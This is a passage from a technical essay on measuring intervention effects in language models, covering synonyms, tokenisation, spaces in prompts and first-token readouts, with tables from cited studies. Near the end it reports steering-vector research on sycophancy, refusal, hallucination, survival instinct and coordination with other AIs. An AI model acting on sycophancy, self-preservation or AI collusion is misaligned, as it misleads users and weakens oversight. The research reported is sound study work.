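| "doctor" | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.18 |
| "physician" | 0.05 | 0.30 | +1.79 |
| Either word | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.45 |

With "doctor" as the target, the intervention seems to suppress the idea of a doctor. With the pair, it promotes the idea, and the extra 0.20 of probability comes from unrelated words. (Averaging the two words' changes would give +0.80, which overstates the gain because "physician" started out so unlikely.)

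The log-probability of "doctor" is the log-probability of the pair plus the logarithm of "doctor"'s share of the pair's probability. That share falls from 86% to 45%, which lowers the log-probability of "doctor" by 0.63 nats. The pair's log-probability rises by 0.45 nats, so the net change for "doctor" is −0.18 nats. The single-token measure therefore combines a change in the probability of the shared meaning with a change in how that probability is divided between the two words. Synonyms distort the measured effect only when the intervention changes this division. If "doctor" had kept the same share, its log-probability would have risen by 0.45 nats, as the pair's did.

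*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes the problem in multiple-choice tests, where only one wording of the right answer counts. When the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, the right option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of the probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.".

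The target's wording can matter a great deal. Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-3 to score possible reasons for a bar closing, and "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16, compared with −20 for "it was 3:30AM". When they instead measured the log-probability of "the bar closed" after each reason, both scores were about −12, because the target words were now the same.

Their correction subtracts the answer's log-probability after a neutral prompt, such as "because", from its log-probability after the full question. An intervention's effect is also a difference between two log-probabilities of the same token, so it already removes any penalty for unusual wording that is the same in both runs. This difference doesn't correct for "physician", because its share of the probability changes between the runs.

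### Who decides what belongs in the set?

In the greater-than task, arithmetic determines which tokens count. For "doctor", researchers have to choose which tokens to include, and their choice can change the result. Suppose "surgeon" falls from 0.20 to 0.02 in the same experiment. Adding it to the pair makes the total 0.55 before and 0.57 after, a rise of only 0.04 nats instead of 0.45. A surgeon is a doctor, but a shift from "surgeon" to "physician" is also a change in the kind of doctor the model predicts.

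In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) define the ideal set as everything a model could write to express the same answer. They point out that researchers rarely know every member of this set, since a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and many are partial synonyms. But researchers can often put an upper bound on how much the missing members could matter.

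In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" and its synonyms would be only 0.45, still less than the probability of "whirlpool bath".

The same reasoning can bound the error in an intervention's measured effect. Suppose an intervention lowers the target's probability from 0.80 to 0.60 and raises the total for words that clearly mean something else from 0.15 to 0.37. That leaves 0.05 unclassified before the intervention and 0.03 after. The target and its synonyms together therefore had between 0.80 and 0.85 before, and between 0.60 and 0.63 after. Their combined log-probability fell by between 0.24 and 0.35 nats, so the target's own fall of 0.29 is close to the combined one. The bounds are much wider for "doctor", which has a probability of 0.30,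 unless someone classifies most of the other 0.70.

Researchers can also shrink the unclassified part by listing the possible answers in the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, synonyms could have changed the choice on at most 5% of questions in models trained to follow instructions. But listing the options can also change the behaviour under study. It substantially lowered the accuracy of some models without such training, including OPT 30B.

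### An option letter is not the option

Labelling the options A, B and C avoids synonyms, but a rise in the log-probability of "C" could reflect a shift towards the answer listed under C or just towards the letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by building steering vectors with one assignment of letters to options and testing them with others.

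Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given context. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. They built a vector for each pair of labels by averaging the difference in activations between matched contexts, with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Then they kept the vectors, layer and strength fixed and changed which letter stood for which label.

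Suppose A now stands for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. A vector that steers from taboo towards expected should raise A relative to B if its effect follows the meanings of the labels, and C relative to A if its effect follows the letters used to construct it. Gao and colleagues call these the semantic-label effect and the extraction-index effect. Both are changes in the difference between two log-probabilities, so the result depends on the foil as well as the target. The table gives averages over four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

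| Meaning of A, B, C | Extraction-index effect (nats) | Semantic-label effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the effect on the old letter and the effect on the intended label are identical by definition, so an experiment that never changes the letters can't distinguish them. After every reassignment, the vectors moved the model more toward the old letters than toward the intended labels, and in two cases they moved it away from the intended label. Three of the reassignments only swap two letters, which makes the two effects exact opposites for one pair of labels. Removing that pair didn't change the conclusion.

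The models might have failed to use the new letters correctly. Without steering, their accuracy was only 43% to 52% across the assignments, though guessing would give 33%. Gao and colleagues therefore ran a larger version of the test on 309 pairs of contexts that models classified correctly under all six assignments. The extraction-index effect was still larger, by 0.43 nats.

The larger version also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the effect depended more on the identifier than on its row in the list. It carried over to the other identifiers but was weaker. In Mistral, for example, it fell from 4.68 nats with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers.

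### A small part of the vector does most of the work

To find out how the steering vectors affected the choice of letter, Gao and colleagues computed the gradients of the differences between the letters' logits with respect to the residual stream. These gradients show which directions most affect that choice. In each model, between 4 and 16 directions accounted for over 90% of the gradients' squared length. They then split each steering vector into a part along those directions and a part perpendicular to them.

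The part along those directions contained 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the extraction-index effect, measured here by the probabilities of the options. The part containing the remaining 84.6% kept 1.0% of the effect and didn't steer towards the intended label any better than the full vector, so removing the letter-related part didn't reveal a strong effect on meaning.

The effects also depended on where the researchers collected the activations. They normally collected them at the end of the prompt, after the options. Vectors built from activations at the end of the scenario, before the options, had an extraction-index effect of 0.004 instead of 0.218, and an effect on the intended label of 0.007 instead of 0.017.

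Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. In the larger test, it followed the meaning more than the letters, by 2.20 nats to 1.55. It did the same under all five reassignments on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, while the other three models followed the letters. Qwen's accuracy on MNLI was 61% to 83%, so it may have been better at using the new letters. But Gemma followed the old letters strongly even though its accuracy was nearly as high, at 64% to 67%.

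On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, ok or good, the average over the four models favoured the meaning under every reassignment. That test used different layers, steering strengths and prompts, and didn't match the contexts of the examples, so it's unclear which difference explains the result. A vector therefore doesn't always affect the letter alone, and only reassigning the letters can show whether it does.

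Reassigning the letters while building the vector also helps. When Gao and colleagues averaged vectors from all six assignments, the balance shifted towards the meaning in every model, although in Mistral it was still tilted slightly towards the letters. The averaged vectors had less effect with the original letters (1.26 nats instead of 4.62) but more when the model answered with the label words (3.91 instead of 2.85), so a researcher who compared the vectors only on the original letters would have picked the worse one.

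### Where steering succeeds

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found a related pattern with ordinary words as targets. Billa applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer and scored the layer by how often the right answer ranked first. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the best layer's score predicted how much steering could raise the target's probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

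The choice of target matters because later layers pass much of the steering vector straight through to the output. If multiplying the vector by the unembedding gives the target a high score, adding the vector raises the target's logit. In three models, this score correlated with the effect of steering at 0.73 to 0.84. Representing the concept isn't enough for steering to work. A trained classifier could identify the target prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering in early layers didn't change the target's probability.

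For the concept of odd and even numbers, steering raised the probability of "odd" by only 0.003, and "odd" ranked 13,440th among the tokens that the vector promoted. Steering towards "she" also failed, raising its probability by only 0.012, even though the vector did promote "she". Billa attributes this to a starting probability of about 0.4, which left little room for an increase. That explanation is weak, because "she" could still have gained 0.6, and probability is most sensitive to changes in the logit near 0.5. The effect was also small on a log scale, where the log-probability rose by only about 0.03 nats.

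The two studies make a large effect on the target weaker evidence about a concept, because a vector that favours a token at the output will raise that token's probability whether or not it also carries the meaning. Gao and colleagues could distinguish favouring a token from carrying its meaning because they could reassign the letters. Billa's targets were words, whose meanings stay fixed, but synonyms offer a partial test, since a vector for thinness should raise "slim" as well as "thin". Billa suggests measuring the total probability of all the tokens that fit a concept, and lists knowledge split between near-synonyms as one possible reason why steering looks weak.

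### Choosing the target after seeing the effects

Token probabilities add up to 1, so any intervention that changes them has to raise at least one. Someone who looks through the vocabulary afterwards will always find a token that the intervention promoted, and can usually think of a reason why that token makes sense.

If the target is chosen because it has the largest measured effect, random variation makes that effect look larger than it is. Suppose an intervention has no average effect on any of 20 candidate tokens. Because the experiment covers a limited number of prompts, each measured average has a standard error of 0.2 nats. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 20 measured effects will be about +0.37 nats on average. With all 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary as candidates, the largest will be about +0.85 nats. The errors of related tokens tend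 to be correlated, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

The same thing happens when researchers choose the members of a set after seeing the results. Adding "physician" because it rose changes the effect from −0.18 nats to +0.45, and leaving out "surgeon" because it fell keeps the effect at +0.45. Each choice is easy to defend, so it's better to write down the set before running the intervention, and to report results for both a narrow and a broad set if the boundary is unclear.

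Researchers can also choose the target by a rule set in advance. The model's top prediction before the intervention is a safe choice because it doesn't depend on the intervention's effect. A token is more likely to be the top prediction afterwards if the intervention has raised its probability, so that choice does depend on the effect being measured.

Searching the vocabulary is still a good way to find a target that nobody thought of. Researchers can avoid the inflation by choosing the target on some prompts and measuring its effect on others. The agent-memory study did this for circuit features, choosing them on 70% of its samples and testing them on the remaining 30%. In the example with 20 tokens, the chosen token would still score about +0.37 nats on the prompts used to choose it, but it would average zero on new prompts.

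## How does tokenisation change the number?

Researchers measure the log-probability of a token, although they usually think of the target as a word. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may represent the same word by either of two tokens, or it may have no single token for the word and split it into several.

### Why "D" and " D" are different tokens

Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

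Most tokenisers split the text in front of each space before they merge anything, so their tokens can begin with a space but not end with one (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Are you going to finish that?*). In Llama 3.1, for example, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. The two have separate logits and log-probabilities, and they compete for probability like any other pair of tokens.

In the middle of a sentence, the version of a word with a leading space is normally more likely. The indirect object prompts in Zhang and colleagues' *Beyond Patching* end in "to", so the target is " Laura", with the space. Chat models usually begin a reply on a new line, where the version without the space is more likely.

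### A space at the end of the prompt

*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun et al., 2024) shows how much a single space at the end of a prompt can change the probability of the next word. GPT-2 continues "In the kingdom of the blind, the" with " one" with a probability of 0.98. If the prompt already ends in a space, the proverb has to continue with "one", without the leading space, which has a probability of 0.0000005. The log-probability falls by 14.5 nats, and the model's preferred continuation becomes "ills of the world".

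This happens because the tokeniser almost always attached the space to the word after it in the training data, so GPT-2 rarely saw a lone space followed by "one". A lone space is therefore evidence that no ordinary word comes next.

The same thing happens whenever a prompt stops partway through a token. Xu and colleagues tested this with natural-looking prompts that asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the start of the repetition, which ended either at a token boundary or at a word boundary inside a token. When it ended inside a token, the right continuation was typically about 1,000 times less probable, a loss of 6.9 nats, and larger models did no better. English prompts that end in a complete word mostly avoid the problem, but code prompts often don't, because tokenisers merge runs of punctuation such as "():" into one token.

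The penalty from a stray space in the prompt, like a penalty for unusual wording, cancels out of an intervention's effect if it is the same in both runs. But it makes the target so improbable before the intervention that flattening the distribution can be enough to raise the target's probability. The prompt is also unlike the training data, so a component that seems to suppress "one" might only be responding to the stray space. Printing the model's top few tokens before the experiment catches most of these mistakes.

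### What one space does to test scores

*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured the effect of this choice on 15 models. Multiple-choice prompts often end in "Answer:", and researchers then compare the probabilities of the option letters. Some end the prompt with a space and read "D", while others stop at the colon and read " D". On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, all 15 models scored higher with " D", 13 of them by a statistically significant margin. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

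| Model | Prompt ends in a space, reads "D" | Prompt ends at the colon, reads " D" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, options numbered | 62.21 | 62.21 |

The top two of the 15 models swap places depending on the method. The largest shift was about 11%, for Qwen 2.5 72B on another test, HellaSwag. With numbered options, the two methods gave the same result because Llama's tokeniser splits " 1" into a space and "1", so both methods measure the same token after the same prompt.

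*Mind the Gap* measured models without intervening on them, so its relevance to causal effects is an inference. I think the inference is fair, because accuracy here depends only on which letter scores highest. If a space changes the highest-scoring letter, it must change the differences between the letters' logits, not just lower them all by the same amount. Components that affect those differences after "Answer:" may therefore have different effects after "Answer: ". Running the same ablation with both prompts could test this.

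The tokens in the prompt also matter. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models that answer questions about images. Some tokenisers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A", which the model is supposed to answer with, never appears in the list of options. With such formats, average accuracy fell by 43.4% in LLaVA-1.5 and 18.3% in Qwen2-VL, but did not fall in Phi-4 or Qwen2.5-VL. A study of attention heads that copy the option letter could easily reach different conclusions with "(A)" and "A.", because with these tokenisers "(A)" contains no separate letter token to copy.

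### Answers of several tokens

If the answer has more than one token, the simplest solution is to score the first and ignore the rest. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this for two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the first step alone, and scored the patch by the logit of the answer's first token minus that of the intermediate step's first token. Yavuz lists judging longer answers by their first token as a limitation.

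Comparing the first tokens of the target and the foil fails when those tokens are the same. If the target is "New York" and the foil is "New Delhi", both begin with " New", so the logit difference is zero whatever the intervention does. The log-probability of " New" can still change, but a rise could favour either city. One of Yavuz's questions has a similar problem. It asks for the first name of the person who founded Apple with Steve Wozniak, and the unedited Qwen3-1.7B answers "Steve Jobs". Yavuz used "Jobs" as the foil, which avoids the tie, but the token "Steve" still can't show whether the model is giving the first name or the full name.

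Shared first tokens can be hard to notice, because tokenisers don't cut words where a reader would. GPT-2 XL splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", so "matron" and "mat" have the same first token.

One remedy is to move the shared part into the prompt. After "...the city of New", the experimenter can compare " York" with " Delhi". Because "New" is already in the prompt, the comparison doesn't show why the model would write it.

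Another remedy is to use only single-token answers, as Zhang and colleagues do in a task about the professions of famous people. This avoids splitting the answer across tokens, but it restricts the study to common words, since those get their own tokens, and the mechanism for "philosopher" may differ from the one for a rarer profession.

### Adding or averaging

Researchers can also score the whole answer. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the log-probabilities add:

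log p(answer) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

Scoring a fixed answer still takes only one forward pass, because the researcher can append the answer to the prompt and read each token's log-probability at the position before it.

Some researchers divide this sum by the number of tokens. Suppose an intervention raises the log-probability of the first of three tokens by 1 nat and doesn't change the other two. The sum rises by 1, so the answer is now 2.72 times as probable. The average rises by 0.33, but this figure also depends on how the tokeniser splits the answer. If the same answer had two tokens, the same change in its probability would raise the average by 0.5.

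The usual reason for averaging log-probabilities over tokens is that each additional token lowers the sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage against short ones. This matters less for an intervention's effect, which compares the log-probability of the same answer with and without the intervention.

A different problem with sums is that small, general damage adds up across tokens. An intervention that lowers every token's log-probability by 0.1 nats lowers the sum by 0.2 for a two-token answer and 1.0 for a ten-token answer, so it seems to matter most for long answers. The average falls by 0.1 in both cases. Reporting the change for each token separately lets readers distinguish a large effect on one token from a small effect on all of them. It often shows that the entire change comes from the first token or two, because the rest of a name is nearly certain once the model has begun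 it.

The position of the intervention also matters. A patch at the final prompt position can affect the second and third answer tokens only through attention, whereas a steering vector added at every position changes them directly. An effect summed over the answer tokens is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies where the intervention was applied.

### Does splitting a word make it less probable?

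An ideal model would give a word the same total probability however the tokeniser split it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) asked how far real models fall short of this in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*. They considered how much a word's log-probability would have changed if the vocabulary had lacked a token for it, so that the model had learned "hello", for example, as "he" and "llo".

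Two obvious comparisons fail to isolate the effect of tokenisation on a word's log-probability. Words with their own token are more frequent than words without one, so the two groups differ in more than tokenisation. Comparing both tokenisations of the same word in one model doesn't work either, because the model was trained on only one of them.

Lesci and colleagues relied on the fact that byte-pair encoding adds tokens in order and stops at an arbitrary vocabulary size. With a limit of 32,000, the last token added and the first one left out have nearly the same frequency, but the model receives one as a single token and the other as two. They trained their own models so that they would know which tokens would have been added next. Then they fitted a trend to the log-probabilities of about 5,000 candidates around the limit and measured the jump at the limit. Economists call this a regression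 discontinuity design. It assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at that point, which is plausible here because nobody chose the limit with particular words in mind.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 nats for strings just inside the vocabulary cutoff and −10.60 for strings just outside. This gap of 2.88 nats means that having its own token made a string almost 18 times as probable. In models with 850 million parameters, the gap was about 1 nat. It was much the same at 340 million parameters and didn't shrink as training went on, so it may not disappear with scale. However, the study didn't test larger models, and its data were in English.

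These figures measure how probable a string is, not how much an intervention changes that probability. They still matter when a researcher compares the probabilities of a one-token target and a two-token foil, because having fewer tokens favours the target.

The gap can also change an effect indirectly, through saturation. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.5, and splitting it would lower its log-probability by 1 nat, all on the first piece, which would then start at a probability of 0.18. Raising the relevant logit by 2 adds 0.57 nats to the log-probability of the one-token answer and 1.22 nats to that of the split answer, which starts further below the maximum of zero.

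### A token's probability is not a word's probability

Even when a target word has its own token, the token's probability isn't quite the word's probability, because the model may continue the word. After "I was a", the probability of " mat" includes every case in which the model goes on to write "matron". "Matron" can therefore never have a higher probability than "mat", although it is the more sensible word here, as Oh and Schuler (2024) note in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*. The probabilities of all words can even add up to more than 1. If a model were certain to write " mat" and then "ron", both "mat" and "matron" would get a probability of 1.

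Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, and Oh and Schuler independently derived the same correction. Let B be the probability that the next token starts a new word or ends the text. Then

p(word) = p(the word's tokens) × B after the word / B before the word

The B in the numerator removes cases where the target word continues. The B in the denominator is needed because the word before the target must also be complete. If the context ends in "the", for example, the formula excludes continuations such as "theory". Punctuation usually has to count as starting a new word, or "mat" followed by a full stop would not count as finished. The correction applies to tokenisers that mark the beginnings of words, including those of GPT-2, Pythia and Mistral.

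Taking logarithms gives the correction to an intervention's effect:

effect on the word = effect on its tokens + change in log B after − change in log B before

Pimentel and Meister use the example of "mark" and "marker". Suppose the word before "mark" is certain to be complete, the token " mark" has a probability of 0.10, and the word ends after that token 40% of the time. The word "mark" then has a probability of 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. Suppose an intervention makes "marker" more likely, so the probability of the token " mark" rises to 0.20 but the word ends there only 20% of the time. The token's log-probability rises by 0.69 nats, but the probability of the word "mark" is still 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04.

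How much this matters depends on the target. When Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses, one of reading times and one of word lengths, the corrected probabilities changed the measurements by statistically significant amounts but did not change the conclusions. Oh and Schuler expect the largest corrections where the model gives a space low probability, for instance where a comma is likely. For " Paris" the correction is probably negligible, because few longer words begin with it. For a short token like " mat" the correction is worth computing, by appending the token to the prompt and reading the distribution one position later.

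### Scoring characters instead of tokens

The correction still assumes that the model writes each word with its standard tokens, but the model could also write "hello" as "he" and "llo", or letter by letter. The exact probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of every token sequence that produces it. Vieira and colleagues note that the standard sequence tends to account for most of this total, so for a complete word, adding the other sequences seldom changes the result much.

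Summing matters more when the prompt stops partway through a token. A quick fix called token healing removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model choose a next token that begins with the removed text. This works for the proverb, because the most probable token beginning with a space is " one". It fails on "Hello, worl", whose last two GPT-2 tokens are " wor" and "l". Token healing removes "l", but the model chooses "l" again and then writes "worlwide".

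Vieira and colleagues solve the problem by collecting all token sequences whose text begins with the prompt, including those whose last token runs past the end of the prompt. For "Hello, worl", the sequence ending in " world" has 98.2% of the probability. To get the probability that the next character is "d", they divide the total for "Hello, world" by the total for "Hello, worl". The number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the text, but a search that keeps only the most probable ones gives a good approximation.

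*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) takes a similar approach with a tree of possible sequences. Xu and colleagues found that this method raised accuracy on their repetition task to 100%, while token healing had mixed results. Models such as *Bolmo* (2025) avoid the conversion by predicting the next byte directly.

Character probabilities are awkward to use with interventions because the token sequences in the sum can have different lengths. The last token of the subject may be at a different position in each sequence, and the patch position would have to change to match. In most experiments it's easier to end the prompt at a token boundary and choose a target that starts there.

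### Comparing models with different tokenisers

A nat means the same thing in every model, but the event whose probability is being measured may differ. Suppose one model has a single token for "matron" and another splits it as GPT-2 XL does, and an ablation has these effects:

| | Before | After | Effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, " matron" | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.69 |
| Model B, " mat" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
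| Model B, "ron" after " mat" | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.69 |
| Model B, both tokens | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.69 |

The ablation changes the log-probability of the first token in model A but not in model B, although its effect on the log-probability of the whole word is the same in both. Averaging the effect over tokens would give −0.69 for A and −0.35 for B, a difference that comes entirely from the tokenisers.

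Comparisons between models should therefore use summed log-probabilities of the same string, including the same leading space, and correct for unfinished words where those are likely. Studies that need an average can divide the sum by the number of characters or bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser. For this reason, Vieira and colleagues use bits per byte to report how well models predict text (one nat is 1.44 bits).

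Even then, the two models may start from different probabilities because one of them learned the word in pieces, and saturation will turn that difference into different effects. Using only words that are a single token in every model removes this error, but it leaves out the rare words on which the models may differ most. A study can check how much this omission matters by also reporting effects summed over tokens for a sample of multi-token words.

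## Does a change at the first token predict what the model goes on to write?

A log-probability at the final prompt position describes only the first token of the reply. If a chat model answers a multiple-choice question with "Sure! The correct answer is C", the first token is "Sure" and the answer comes several tokens later. The model may also refuse, or work through the question before answering. The experimenter can still measure log p("C") at the final prompt position, but it describes a reply that begins with "C", which the model is unlikely to write.

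How well the first token can predict the model's answer depends on M, the total probability of the option letters at that token. Suppose that a reply starting with an option letter always gives that letter as its answer. The probability that the model answers C is then at least p("C") and at most p("C") + 1 − M, because the replies that start differently, which have a total probability of 1 − M, might all answer C too. If p("C") is 0.90 and M is 0.97, the model answers C between 90% and 93% of the time. If p("C") is 0.03 and M is 0.04, the range is 3% to 99%.

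### First-token answers and written answers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two disagree in six chat models of the time. They took the option letter with the highest log-probability at the first token and compared it with the option the model chose in its full reply. The questions came from MMLU and from 414 survey items about public issues, and each appeared ten times with its options in different orders. These are the MMLU results, in percent, for a prompt that asked for a single letter:

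| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

A model's first token and its written answer can be about equally accurate overall even when they differ on individual questions. For the second Mistral model, the two accuracies are only 0.4 points apart, but the first token and the written answer differ on one question in ten.

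On the survey questions, disagreement between the first token and the written answer reached 66.2%, for Llama 2 7B. That model refused up to 51.4% of the time, which explains part of the disagreement, but many mismatches did not involve refusal. Telling the models to start with a letter reduced disagreement in five of the six. Showing them a sample question with "Answer: C" often increased it. With that example, Llama 2 70B's first token favoured C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the instruction to start with a letter, while its written answers were spread more evenly. Wang and colleagues also cite Lyu and colleagues, who found a similar mismatch the same year, mainly in overall accuracy.

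These rates come from models that are now old. Disagreement fell with model size in the Llama 2 family, so it may be lower in current models that answer directly. But when a model reasons before it answers, the first token begins the reasoning rather than the answer.

### Moving the readout to the answer

One remedy is to pre-fill the reply. The experimenter writes its opening, such as "The answer is", after the marker that starts the assistant's turn, then reads the next token. The agent-memory study did this by ending each prompt with the opening of a structured reply. In their experiments on reassigned letters, Gao and colleagues avoided preambles in a related way, by leaving out the chat formatting and ending the prompt with "Answer:". They limit their conclusions to prompts of that kind.

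Pre-filling puts the answer at the final prompt position, but it also makes the model answer when it might have done something else. Suppose a model refuses a question 10% of the time and answers C in 70% of the remaining cases. An intervention raises the refusal rate to 90% and changes nothing else. With "The answer is" pre-filled, the probability of "C" is 70% with or without the intervention, so the measured effect is zero. Without the pre-filled words, the intervention reduces the share of replies that answer C from 63% to 7%, a drop of 2.2 nats in log-probability.

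The experimenter can instead let the model write and look for the first token that carries content. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, skip spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", then measure how concentrated the distribution is at the next token:

confidence = 1 − (entropy of the top 100 tokens / log 100)

The entropy uses the top 100 probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. Confidence is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if the 100 tokens are equally likely. Gabriel and Wang tested how well confidence separates right from wrong answers in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 82.0% of the time on average. A method that samples ten more answers and checks how many agree in meaning scored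 79.3%. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, but first-token confidence needs one generated answer instead of eleven.

This result is compatible with the mismatches in Llama 2. Gabriel and Wang located the start of the answer in the reply instead of assuming that it came first, and the first token of a short factual answer often commits the model to a name. They also measured how certain the model was, not which answer it would give, and they point out that a confidently wrong model gets a high score. Since they didn't edit the model, the result can't show that an intervention's effect on the first token carries through to the text it goes on to write.

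Searching for the first content token is also a problem because the runs with and without the intervention may open differently. If one begins "The answer is" and the other "I would guess", the difference in the answer tokens' log-probabilities includes the effect of the wording. Scoring both runs after the same opening removes the effect of the wording difference. If that opening comes from the model's own unedited reply, it is at least one the model would write.

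### Steering letters and steering text

Gao and colleagues tested whether an effect on option letters carries over to free text. They applied published steering vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth) to two Llama 2 chat models. In the multiple-choice test, they measured how much steering changed the difference in log-probability between the letter for the behaviour and the other letter. In the open-ended test, the chat models answered without a list of options, and three language models rated the replies from 0 to 10 for the behaviour. On 180 replies that people also rated, the language models' scores and the human scores had a correlation of 0.93.

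| Behaviour | Model | Effect on letters (nats) | Effect on rating of free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| Hallucination | 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| Refusal | 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 |
| Refusal | 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 |

Refusal steering shifted the models strongly toward the letter of the refusing option but didn't make them refuse more in free text. Sycophancy steering didn't shift them toward the letter of the sycophantic option but raised sycophancy in the text, mostly in the smaller model. Even for hallucination, where the average effects on letters and text agree, only the 13B model showed a clear effect on text.

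When Gao and colleagues swapped the letters of the two options, the effects for hallucination and refusal stayed at 94% to 110% of their original size, so the refusal result isn't another case of a vector that favours a particular letter. The steering wasn't too weak in the open-ended test either, since that test used twice the strength.

A threshold may explain it. The models always wrote their most likely token, so a refusal would appear only if its opening words were the most likely. If those words start with a probability of 0.001, a gain of 3 nats raises it to only 0.02. Measuring the log-probability of typical refusal openings on the open-ended prompts would test this explanation. A threshold can't explain the sycophancy result, where the text changed and the letters did not. The stronger steering may have contributed to that result.

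Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, report closer agreement between multiple-choice and free-text tests. They compared four ways of building a steering vector for seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The usual method of subtracting one average from another gave the best multiple-choice results on all seven. When GPT-4 rated the model's free text from 1 to 10, the same method came first on four behaviours and second on the other three, behind a method that trains a classifier.

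The agreement covers which method works best but not how far a given behaviour moves, as their results for the averaging method show. Each column gives the result with the vector added minus the result with it subtracted.

| Behaviour | Probability of the letter (percentage points) | Rating of free text |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 64.3 | 0.40 |
| Accepting correction | 61.4 | 2.28 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 55.0 | 0.22 |
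| Self-awareness | 50.4 | 0.76 |
| Survival instinct | 39.6 | 0.89 |
| Wealth seeking | 35.6 | 0.44 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 33.2 | 2.66 |

Refusal had the largest effect on the answer letters and the second smallest on the generated text, while one-boxing had the smallest effect on the letters and the largest on the text. With seven behaviours, the rank correlation of −0.46 between the columns is indistinguishable from no relationship. Im and Li also used the same method to build a separate vector for each test and tuned the strength only for multiple choice, so the table doesn't compare the effects of a single vector.

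For a particular behaviour, the method with the better multiple-choice score may still have less effect on the text the model writes. For accepting correction, the averaging method scored better on multiple choice, but the classifier method changed the text rating by 7.58, more than three times as much as the averaging method did.

### When the model reasons first

An intervention can ruin a model's direct answers without affecting the answers it gives after writing out its reasoning. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) studies how the vision-language model Gemma-4-26B decides which of two options matches a pattern by its relations. Patching each attention head in turn showed that a few heads accounted for almost all of the effect on the logit difference between "A" and "B". Setting the three heads with the largest effects to zero reduced the accuracy of direct answers to chance, but accuracy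 returned to 100% when the ablated model wrote out its reasoning first. The first-token measure had correctly identified heads that the direct answer needs, but the model could reach the answer without them by reasoning in text.

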